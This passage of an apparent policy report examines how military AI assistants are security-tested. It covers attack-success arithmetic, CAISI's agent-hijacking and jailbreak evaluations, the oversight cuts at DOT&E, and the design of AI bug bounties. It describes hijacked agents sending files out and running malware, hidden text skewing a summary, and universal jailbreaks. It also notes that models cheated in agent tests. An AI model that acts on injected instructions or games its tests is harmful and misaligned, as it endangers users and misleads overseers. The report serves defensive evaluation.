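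Other orders push for faster approvals. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the department 120 days to revise its buying procedures so that it could rapidly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. Basumallik and colleagues couldn't tell whether anyone would coordinate this with the assessment team, whose framework isn't due until the following year. Section 1521 of the act also sets mandatory timelines for officials handling ATOs for cloud services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). An official with a deadline and no agreed standard for injection tests will find it easier to check what scanners already measure, though faster decisions aren't necessarily worse.

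### A reporting programme for AI failures

None of these sections covers what a user should do when an approved assistant goes wrong. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains a proposal to address this. The subcommittee's text of May 2026 would create one programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department.

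Incidents would include unintended harm from an AI system, operation outside approved limits, a serious loss of performance and near misses. If the logistics officer noticed that hidden text in an inspection report had kept any mention of the cracked rotor blades out of her summary, she would have to report it even if no helicopter had flown. A designated official would decide whether to respond locally, through the programme that runs the system or across the whole department. For a department-wide problem, the official would require a plan to correct it and proof that the fixes were in place before the system continued in use.

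That last rule is strict enough that, applied to GenAI.mil, it could interrupt the work of more than a million people, so officials would have a reason to classify a flaw as less serious than it is. Another rule should encourage honest reports by barring the department from punishing service members, civilian employees, contractors or subcontractors who report in good faith. It would not cover outside researchers, who would still need the safe harbour of a bug bounty or disclosure programme. The official would also look for patterns across reports, which could help an authorising official who is about to approve a model that has already failed elsewhere.

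The programme isn't law. The House passed a bill containing it on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, a Senate vote to begin debate had failed over funding and military action against Iran. Staff from the two chambers began merging the House bill with the Senate committee's version in September, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported that the bill was still in final negotiations on 2 December. The main disputes are about money, Iran and weapons purchases, not the AI programme, so the programme may well become law if the bill does.

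The House bill also contains a framework to speed up approval of AI models on the department's shared platforms. If both provisions pass, the department would approve models faster and learn more systematically what goes wrong with them afterwards. That could be a reasonable trade if officials act on the reports.

### Britain and NATO

In 2023 Britain's Ministry of Defence replaced one-off security accreditation for new systems with a policy called Secure by Design. The people in charge of a programme are now responsible for its cyber risk for as long as the system is in use. In principle this suits a changing model better than an ATO does, because responsibility continues after the system is approved. But it also gives more of the decision to the programme's own leaders, who usually want the system in service.

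The ministry added JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, for AI, and its first part appeared in November 2024. Unlike the American guide, it is a directive that ministry staff must follow. It covers ethics, safety and reliability as well as security, and it requires senior officers to take responsibility for AI in their parts of the organisation. Projects with greater ethical risk need approval from more senior people, and the most serious cases can reach ministers.

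JSP 936 would therefore cover both misleading summaries and leaks in a British version of the assistant, whereas in the American process someone else is formally responsible for the model's performance. The British approach suits an LLM better because the two kinds of failure overlap. But the directive's aims are broad and it sets no limit on how many injections the division's assistant may follow, so it still depends on what its users accept as evidence.

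NATO's approach is looser still, since each member approves its own systems. In 2021 the allies agreed on six principles for using AI, including reliability, traceability and the ability to switch a system off. A review board later began work on a certification standard to turn the principles into checks, and in its revised strategy of 2024 NATO called for a network of testing facilities across the alliance. Meanwhile, NATO acquired its own version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025, only about six months after setting out what it needed.

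An American authorization to operate (ATO) doesn't approve an AI assistant for a British or NATO network. Allies that want to share an assistant will have to exchange test results and agree on what counts as a pass, but each country's vendor may have reasons to keep some results private.

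## What security tests can show

An attack success rate means little without the test conditions. If British testers report that 2% of attacks on an assistant succeeded and American testers report 40%, they may have tested the same assistant but allowed the British attackers one attempt and the Americans 25.

### Designing a test

A team that tests the logistics officer's assistant has to choose the attacker's goal, access, budget and number of attempts, and decide how to judge success. Each choice can raise or lower the result.

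Some goals are much easier for attackers to achieve than others. The US AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, tried to hijack an AI agent for five purposes. The simplest was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the most elaborate was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an average success rate of 57%, with a high rate for running a malicious program and a low rate for stealing the files. A tester who wanted a reassuring figure could choose a goal with many steps, because an attack with four steps that each work 80% of the time succeeds only 41% of the time.

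The way a request states its goal can also change whether a model refuses it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a web browser's software without such a purpose.

Access means where the attacker can put text, what he knows about the defences and how much of the result he can see. Attackers who knew how the MELON defence worked beat it more often than those who didn't. Budget means the attacker's time, skill and computing power. CAISI's automated attacker tried one candidate attack after another on GLM-5.2, and CAISI plotted the success rate of the best attack found so far. A curve like this is more useful than a single figure, because a single figure depends on when the tester stopped.

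The success rate also depends on which attempts testers count. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a paper on a public contest, distinguishes attempts from submissions. Contestants could try an attack, read the agent's response and submit only what looked promising. If a contestant made 100 attempts, submitted five and succeeded with two, the success rate would be 2% of attempts or 40% of submissions.

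A program often judges an attack by checking whether the agent took the forbidden action. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, a human attack counted only if the agent also completed the user's own task, while their automated attacks only had to achieve the attacker's goal. The human attackers did better even though they faced a stricter standard. For jailbreaks, CAISI measures how much relevant detail an answer contains, because a model can comply and still write nothing useful. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

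Automatic judges make mistakes. CAISI found that models had cheated in its agent tests, and it recommends reviewing transcripts. Reviewing them also matters in security tests, because an agent that never opens the email containing the attack will otherwise appear to have resisted it.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

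$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A defence that stops 99% of attacks will probably fail at least once against someone who can send 100 malicious documents. If each document independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

Measured results tend to be lower than the formula predicts from an average success rate. The table compares the formula's predictions with the results of CAISI's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 4.5.

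| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

This is probably because some attacks almost never succeed, however often anyone repeats them. If four out of five goals had a 71% chance of success per attempt and the fifth had none, the average success rate would be 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. More attempts wouldn't raise it. The formula works for each goal separately but not for the average across goals.

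A test with no successful attacks doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. If 300 random trials all fail, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

If every attack in a test fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Lowering that bound to 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a successful attack. If a system blocks all 300 attacks in a test, attacks could still succeed nearly 1% of the time, and at that rate an attacker with 100 attempts would probably get in.

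Repeating the same attack adds less information than trying a new one. The firm that tested Claude Code's Auto Mode ran 72 scenarios ten times each without a successful attack. If those were 720 independent trials, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.4%. If the repeats added no information, only 72 trials would count and the bound would be about 4%. Neither bound applied to Johann Rehberger's later attack, which usually succeeded, because it was unlike those the firm had sampled.

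An attacker who learns between attempts breaks both calculations. His chance of success changes from one attempt to the next, so the probability of at least one success becomes

$$1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_k)$$

Suppose an attacker starts with a 1% chance of success and learns enough from each failure to add one percentage point. He then has a 43% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and a 90% chance within 20. If he learned nothing, the figures would be 10% and 18%. The upper bound fails for a similar reason, because it applies to attacks drawn at random from some collection, whereas a determined attacker looks for one that works and may have to invent it.

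### The American government's hijacking tests

In January 2025 the institute measured how much difference new attacks make. It tested an agent based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Nasr and colleagues later used. That model was among the best at resisting the attacks supplied with AgentDojo, and the strongest of them succeeded only 11% of the time.

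Staff from the American institute and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the user's tasks in one of AgentDojo's four environments and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the set-aside tasks, which shows that it hadn't simply been fitted to the tasks used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

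The red team also added more serious goals, such as running a program from an untrusted address and sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and frequently achieved them. The test code for the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* is public, so others can repeat the work. CAISI doesn't say how long the red team spent on its attacks, so the effort needed to go from 11% to 81% is unknown. The model is also long out of date, but the result is still a good reason to distrust any test that uses only known attacks.

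### Tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using the leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

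NIST's summary gives the hijacking result only as a ratio. A ratio of 12 could mean 12% compared with 1%, or 60% compared with 5%, and a buyer would need to know the actual rates.

The presentation was also political. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* drew attention to the phrase "adversary AI". CAISI had reasons to welcome this result, because President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered it to evaluate Chinese models and it is the American industry's main contact in government. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is a reason for an independent team to repeat them.

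CAISI's later work suggests that its findings aren't always unfavourable to Chinese models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) noted CAISI's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. In May 2026, however, CAISI found that the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It had chosen the benchmarks in advance, which prevents a tester from picking the ones that produce the desired answer. The 2026 evaluation covered ability and cost but not hijacking.

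CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 covered hijacking. It tested 31 publicly known attacks with four malicious goals, delivering the text through emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI used separate practice scenarios to pick the strongest attack for each model, goal and delivery method, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2.

CAISI then used its automated attacker, which looks for weaknesses in the particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This part covered only one goal and one route, with five runs, so CAISI says only that the model is "probably" more robust to hijacking than other open-weight models.

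The comparison with American models can't show how much of their lead comes from their developers' protective filters, a flaw that is hard to avoid. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but reached the American models through cloud services with those filters switched on. The test therefore compares a model on its own with complete products, which is reasonable for a buyer choosing between the two. CAISI warns that the Chinese companies' own services might give different results.

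The US Defense Department cannot choose DeepSeek's products because the defence authorisation act for 2026 bans them, as Basumallik and colleagues point out. The tests matter more to allies without such a ban, and the department can use them as a model for testing the American products it does buy.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the public contest reported in the 2026 paper, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack against every model. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. A tester with a small budget could therefore start with attacks that have already beaten a robust model.

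### Testing before release on GenAI.mil

The public knows little about how the US Defense Department tested the models on GenAI.mil. The best account comes from one former official who took part in such tests and, speaking anonymously to Nextgov, called the process "arduous". The National Security Agency looks for ways in or out, while the Defense Information Systems Agency has to find the computing resources, keep track of users and their security conditions, gather the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask. An OpenAI official had expected ChatGPT Mil to launch in early July, almost two months before it did, but nobody has said publicly whether a security problem caused the delay.

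The War Department seems to have published neither attack success rates for any of these models nor the attackers' goals, access or number of attempts. In its launch announcement, it claimed that IL5 certification made the tools "secure for operational use". According to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026), OpenAI has said that data on GenAI.mil stays within the government environment and doesn't train its public models. Both statements are about protecting data and don't address how well the models resist hijacking.

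DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* reports that the office responsible for GenAI.mil didn't reply to detailed questions in the week after the launch. Google confirmed that the product used retrieval but didn't answer specific questions about it. When Grok joined the portal in August, xAI and SpaceX didn't respond to Vincent.

A good test result could soon be out of date because the model may be replaced. ChatGPT Mil launched with a model called GPT-5.4 Terra, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that GPT-5.6 Terra would replace it soon. Results also depend on the settings used. A defence official told DefenseScoop that Gemini drew on stored web pages unless the user switched this off, and that most users wouldn't know to look for the setting. A test with web content switched off would miss attacks that arrive through those pages.

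The department could publish success rates and test conditions while keeping the successful attacks secret, since a list of them would help an enemy. CAISI does roughly this. It keeps its hijacking benchmark private but publishes the benchmark's design and results. The commands that depend on the portal should at least see the figures. The Navy ordered its organisations to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April 2026, so they could not realistically wait for better evidence.

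The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the department should rely less on vendors' tests and occasional trials. It recommends that the department run its own tests, based on military missions, and continue them after purchase. These tests would address the problem of changing models, as long as they include new attacks.

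### The operational test office

The department already has an office that independently assesses whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Congress created the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, and by law no weapon can go into full production without its approval, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. It isn't clear whether the office ever examined GenAI.mil, which is not a weapon. The office would be an obvious candidate to examine Agent Network, whose agents are meant to help carry out strikes.

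In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's testing office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support within a week. Accounts of its earlier size differ. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 82 civilians, CBS News gives 118, and Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 126 authorised positions. Vacant posts may explain much of the difference.

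Hegseth argued that an internal review had found redundant work that the law didn't require, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The office had cost about $377 million. The armed services have their own test teams, so some duplication is plausible. He also wanted weapons to reach troops faster. In November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Slow testing can endanger soldiers if they have to fight with older equipment in the meantime.

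Critics replied that so few people couldn't do the work. Robert Behler, who led the testing office during Trump's first term, said it would not be able to meet its obligations to Congress. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter citing GAO's finding that the senior civilians who lost their posts had brought the testing office closer in standing to the military leaders of weapons programmes.

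GAO's audit supports much of this criticism. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after holding fairly steady since 2021, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some programmes had finished testing or been cancelled, so the cuts don't account for the whole fall. The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, often outside their expertise. GAO also reported that the loss of one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. It warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, but didn't identify a case of this.

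Oversight was already thin for programmes on a faster purchasing route that skips some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 of them. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) suggests that Congress consider whether it needs to explicitly require oversight of these programmes and of classified ones. Congress's decision could determine whether the most sensitive military AI is tested independently.

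The savings are real, but the services' own test teams are a poor substitute for the office because they belong to the organisations that want the weapons. The case for an outside check is particularly strong for AI, because a tester who tries only familiar attacks can truthfully report that a system resisted all of them, even if it is vulnerable to others.

In 2026 the office also removed its public reports from its website, including ones that had been available for years, and readers now need a department identity card to see them. An official said that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). This is a reasonable concern, and another example of the aggregation problem. But the law requires the office to publish its annual reports,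 and removing the old ones does not affect copies that foreign intelligence services have already downloaded.

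## How a bug bounty for an AI model is designed

A test team tries only the attacks its members think of, so a bug bounty pays outsiders to search as well. A cheaper alternative is a vulnerability disclosure programme, a standing channel for reports that usually pays nothing. AI developers have copied most of their bounty rules from ordinary software bounties, and some of those rules suit language models poorly.

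### The path of an ordinary report

Suppose the web address of a researcher's saved chat ends in a number. She saves another chat in a second account of her own, then returns to the first account and replaces the number in the address with the second chat's number. If the second chat opens, the website isn't checking who owns each chat, so any user could read anyone else's.

Under the rules of Anthropic's security bounty as of May 2026, for example, the researcher files such a report on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies. She has to include a working demonstration and enough detail for someone else to repeat it. She was right to use two accounts of her own, because the rules forbid attacks on other people's accounts and any exploitation beyond the minimum that proves the flaw. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. Its staff then repeat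 her steps and check whether someone else reported the flaw first, since only the first reproducible report earns money. In a typical bounty, staff also grade the flaw's severity, which determines the payment. Engineers add the missing check and run her demonstration again to make sure it now fails. She can publish once Anthropic gives written permission.

Everyone involved can tell whether this flaw is present. It appears on every attempt and has a single cause, and a few lines of code fix it.

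### What is different about a model

A model chooses its words partly at random, so an attack that worked for the researcher may fail when the company tries it. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March, therefore accepts a hijacked agent as a flaw only if the attack works at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). An attack that works 60% of the time should qualify, but if the staff try it once, they have a 40% chance of seeing it fail. If they try it ten times and require five successes, they will still wrongly reject it about 17% of the time. With 20 tries and ten required successes, that falls to about 13%.

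The threshold reduces the staff's work, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attack that works 10% of the time doesn't qualify, yet an attacker who used it against 1,000 people's assistants would hijack about 100 assistants.

The harm from a model's answer also depends on what attackers can already do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been serious, but finding it today would give an attacker nothing because every scanner detects it. The user's identity matters too. Writing a program that exploits a flaw is routine work for a tester who has the owner's permission and often a crime for someone who doesn't, though the model's answer may be identical.

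Duplicates are harder to recognise in a model than in ordinary software. Anthropic pays one bounty for vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, but nobody can point to the weights that let a jailbreak through the way a programmer can point to the missing check on the saved chats. It's therefore unclear whether the same trick in French is a new flaw. The staff could repair one version and see if the other still works, but then the researcher's pay would depend on how broad a repair the company chose. Something like this already happens with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The company is working on a general repair for ways around the agent's permission prompt, and warns researchers that it will probably close new reports as duplicates if the repair will cover them.

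The repair itself is less certain. Retraining the model takes time and may change its behaviour elsewhere. Adding the attack to a filter's training examples is quicker but can block requests from honest users, who would not be affected by an ownership check added to the website. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. It calls this precaution the "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

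### Why some programmes exclude jailbreaks

Google launched a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that it covers attacks that change a victim's account, leak sensitive data or steal a model's weights, but not jailbreaks or prompt injections. Google seems to pay for the damage to a victim, whatever the method, which would explain why the programme covers data leaks but not prompt injection, an obvious way to make an assistant leak someone's mail. An older version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* supports this reading, because it included injections that secretly changed a victim's account but excluded jailbreaks in the user's own session.

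This follows the traditional idea of a security flaw, in which someone gets past a barrier that protects another person's data. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot in his own session has not attacked any other user, and any harm comes later, when he acts on the answer.

Google also has a practical reason. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, quote its view that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also tried the feedback buttons that Google offers instead of a bounty, and found nowhere to describe how a jailbreak works and no promise of a reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon.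 He received only an automatic response.

Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave both have a stake in better reporting channels, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. But their criticism is fair, because a company can decline to pay for jailbreaks and still give researchers an address where someone reads the reports.

Companies that pay for jailbreaks mostly want universal ones. Narrow jailbreaks are common, and a single forbidden answer is seldom enough to carry out an attack. If an attack needs ten answers and a technique has an independent 70% chance of getting each one, it gets all ten only about 3% of the time. At 95% per answer, it gets all ten about 60% of the time. A technique that works on nearly every request is therefore far more dangerous than one that works on most, so it makes sense for a company with a limited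 budget to pay for the more reliable technique.

### The current programmes compared

| Programme and date of rules | Pays for | Excludes | Top reward | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security (May 2026) | Flaws in code and infrastructure | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | No figure in the policy | Allowed after written confirmation |
| Anthropic, model safety (March 2026) | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Narrow jailbreaks, ordinary software flaws | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement, even after repair |
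| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks (mid-2026) | Nothing, but accepts reports on Fable 5 | Other subjects | None | Allowed once the timing is agreed |
| OpenAI, safety (March 2026) | Hijacked agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks | $7,500 | No terms in the announcement |
| OpenAI, biology (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Everything else | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
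| Google, AI products (October 2025) | Harm to a victim's account or data, theft of weights | Jailbreaks and other content problems | $20,000 before bonuses | Allowed, with reasonable notice to Google |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) and OpenAI (2026) give the terms for biological jailbreaks. The journalist Tom Quinn reports the top reward for OpenAI's safety bounty and a figure of $100,000 for its separate security bounty. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* says bonuses can raise Google's top reward to $30,000.

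Microsoft and Mozilla also run programmes, though these details are older and may have changed. In early 2025 Microsoft offered up to $30,000 for flaws in its Copilot assistants and excluded prompt injections that affect only the person who types them. It asked researchers not to publish until it had a fix, whereas Google asks only for reasonable notice. Mozilla's 0DIN, which opened in 2024 with rewards of up to $15,000, is unusual because it buys jailbreaks of other companies' models and passes them on to the developers. A researcher can therefore be paid for a jailbreak that the developer's own bounty excludes.

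### Access and proof

A bug bounty for universal jailbreaks needs a precise definition of what counts as one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (April 2026) required a single prompt that got the model to answer all five forbidden questions, starting from a new conversation and without triggering the company's moderation. Requiring a new conversation prevents researchers from gradually getting the model to comply over a long exchange that nobody else could repeat. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had ten questions and offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer them all, or $10,000 if a team needed several prompts.

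Anthropic's biological programme pays on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are. This is fairer to researchers who nearly succeed, but Anthropic doesn't share its grading rubric, so they can't predict what their work will earn.

Both companies choose who may take part. Anthropic gives the people it accepts free access to its latest model with the current filters, for authorised testing only, and shows them the questions. Publishing the questions would tell attackers what the company most wants to hide, and would let a developer or researcher prepare only for those questions. In some rounds, Anthropic has let participants attack filters before their release so that it could fix any flaws first.

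### Scoring a jailbreak

Jailbreaks have no agreed severity scale, unlike ordinary software flaws, which are scored from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Even with that system, Microsoft and the US government's vulnerability database scored the EchoLeak flaw almost two points apart. The need for a jailbreak scale became obvious in June 2026, when the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its release because of an alleged jailbreak. Anthropic then began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

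The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders award points for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. The total determines the level. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, scoring stops and the level is 0. Graders may raise the final level if they think the points understate the risk, but may not lower it.

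A simpler invented score shows how the main factors interact. Let *r* be the share of runs in which a jailbreak works on the requests it covers, *c* the share of forbidden requests it covers, and *h* the harm its answers make possible, from 0 to 4. The score is

$$S = r \times c \times h$$

A tester tries three jailbreaks on ten forbidden requests, with 20 runs of each.

| What the jailbreak does | *r* | *c* | *h* | *S* |
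|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the model insult people | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gets one expert-level answer | 0.90 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.36 |
| Gets useful help with most steps of an attack | 0.60 | 0.8 | 3 | 1.44 |

The jailbreak that makes the model produce insults is the most reliable and the broadest, but it scores zero when the factors are multiplied because it enables no serious harm. If the points were added, it would still get some for breadth, which is why Anthropic needs the rule that stops the scoring.

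The jailbreak that helps with most steps scores four times as high as the one with a single expert answer, although it fails more often. This understates the difference, because an attacker can ask again. Replacing *r* with the chance of at least one success in five tries changes the scores to about 2.4 and 0.4. Retrying is less useful if the attacker can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so Anthropic's draft gives fewer points to a jailbreak whose output needs an expert to sort it.

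A formula like this can badly underrate the single expert answer. If that answer revealed an unknown flaw in software that every hospital uses, 0.36 would be far too low. Anthropic lists such a case as a reason to raise the level by hand.

Who scores a jailbreak also matters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers who boast about their safeguards have a reason to grade a jailbreak as minor. They want developers to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. Anthropic's draft moves towards this but covers only cyber jailbreaks.

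### Whether the pay is too low

The top rewards for universal jailbreaks look small compared with the $250,000 that Google still pays for a complete attack on its Chrome browser. If 100 people each spent 50 hours on a $50,000 prize and one of them won it, their average return would be only $10 an hour. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic has warned that a lack of well-paid channels could tempt researchers to sell jailbreaks on a black market. That warning is hard to reconcile with Anthropic paying nothing for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

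The companies can reply that they have raised their rewards. Anthropic's top reward rose from $15,000 in its 2024 programme to $25,000 in the next and then to $35,000, and OpenAI doubled its top reward in July 2026. They can't outbid a foreign intelligence service, so a bounty mainly attracts people who would rather not sell to one. The rewards need to be high enough to pay those people for their time. $50,000 may be enough for a universal jailbreak that takes a specialist several months, but $7,500 seems low for a way to hijack agents used by millions of people.

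### Secrecy and legal protection

People who join Anthropic's biological programme are allowed to say that it exists and that they take part. They need permission to reveal almost anything else, including jailbreaks Anthropic has already fixed. OpenAI's biological programme has similar terms.

Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer fixes the flaw would let anyone use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object that the secrecy never ends. Software researchers traditionally waited a few months for a fix and then published. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest keeping harmful answers and full prompts secret, but letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. They also want exceptions for warning governments and other developers.

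The exception for other developers is particularly important because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* described two such jailbreaks. Under the current agreements, it is unclear whether a researcher who reported one to a company could warn the others, even though doing so would reveal nothing to the public.

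Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks shows that a developer can do without a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to government pressure over Fable 5. Another possible reason is that a software flaw loses much of its value once everyone has patched it, while instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous. That is a reason to hide the instructions, but not the fact that a model gave them out.

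Researchers also need a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against those who follow the rules. Anthropic's security policy contains one, but Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, and a company's promise can't bind a prosecutor or another company. A researcher who tests a jailbreak by asking a model for forbidden content usually breaks the developer's terms of use, and the safe harbour may not cover them if the security programme excludes jailbreaks. A developer could easily remove this doubt by extending the safe harbour to research on model problems, as OpenAI did in 2024, even though it refused to pay for such problems under its security bounty.

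### Testing the repair

One more attempt to exploit the saved-chat flaw is enough to confirm that engineers have repaired it. A jailbreak that fails once after a repair may have failed by chance, so staff need to run it many times. They also need to try it in other wordings and languages, because a filter may recognise little beyond the original prompt. The researcher who found the jailbreak is often the best person to do this. A company that wants her to try should pay for a way around the repair as a new finding, because otherwise she has no reason to return.

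The staff should also send the repaired system legitimate requests and count how many it now blocks. They should keep the jailbreak and run it against every new model, since even a replacement trained from scratch could have the same weakness. Anthropic's terms allow this because the company may keep participants' submissions for as long as it likes.

### Proposals for shared rules

Shayne Longpre and colleagues made the broadest proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Researchers would report flaws in AI systems on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct while looking for them. Developers would open disclosure programmes that cover safety problems as well as security flaws, and would give researchers a safe harbour. A shared centre would then send each report to everyone affected by the flaw, which could include the model's developer, companies that build products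 on the model and developers of other models with the same weakness.

The proposed shared centre is the most ambitious part and probably the most useful to armed forces, which often buy a model through another company and might never hear about flaws reported to its developer. One precedent is the CERT Coordination Center, which has passed reports of software flaws to the affected companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT's existing process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further by having an independent body grade jailbreaks, pay for them with the developers' money and publish how long each repair took. They concede that FLARE-AI depends on developers choosing to respond.

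In September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute published *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post on how a developer should run its own programme. It adapts the NCSC's advice on ordinary vulnerability disclosure to "safeguard bypasses", which include jailbreaks. Professional Security reports that the post draws partly on the institute's experience of judging a public contest to hijack AI agents.

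According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the agencies recommend that a developer state clearly what counts as success and look for weaknesses itself before inviting the public. Otherwise it would pay outsiders for flaws that its own staff could easily have found. They also recommend making reports easy to reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique ID. Because a model's output can vary randomly, an ID that linked to the full conversation, the model version and the settings would help staff reproduce the flaw.

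The agencies warn that a bounty doesn't make a model safe by itself, and that a developer without good basic security shouldn't start one. They don't say how to grade a bypass when nobody knows where customers will use the model. This is a problem for a scale like Anthropic's, because a jailbreak that is harmless in a public chatbot could be serious in an assistant with access to a maintenance database.

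### Too many reports, and flaws that nobody can repair

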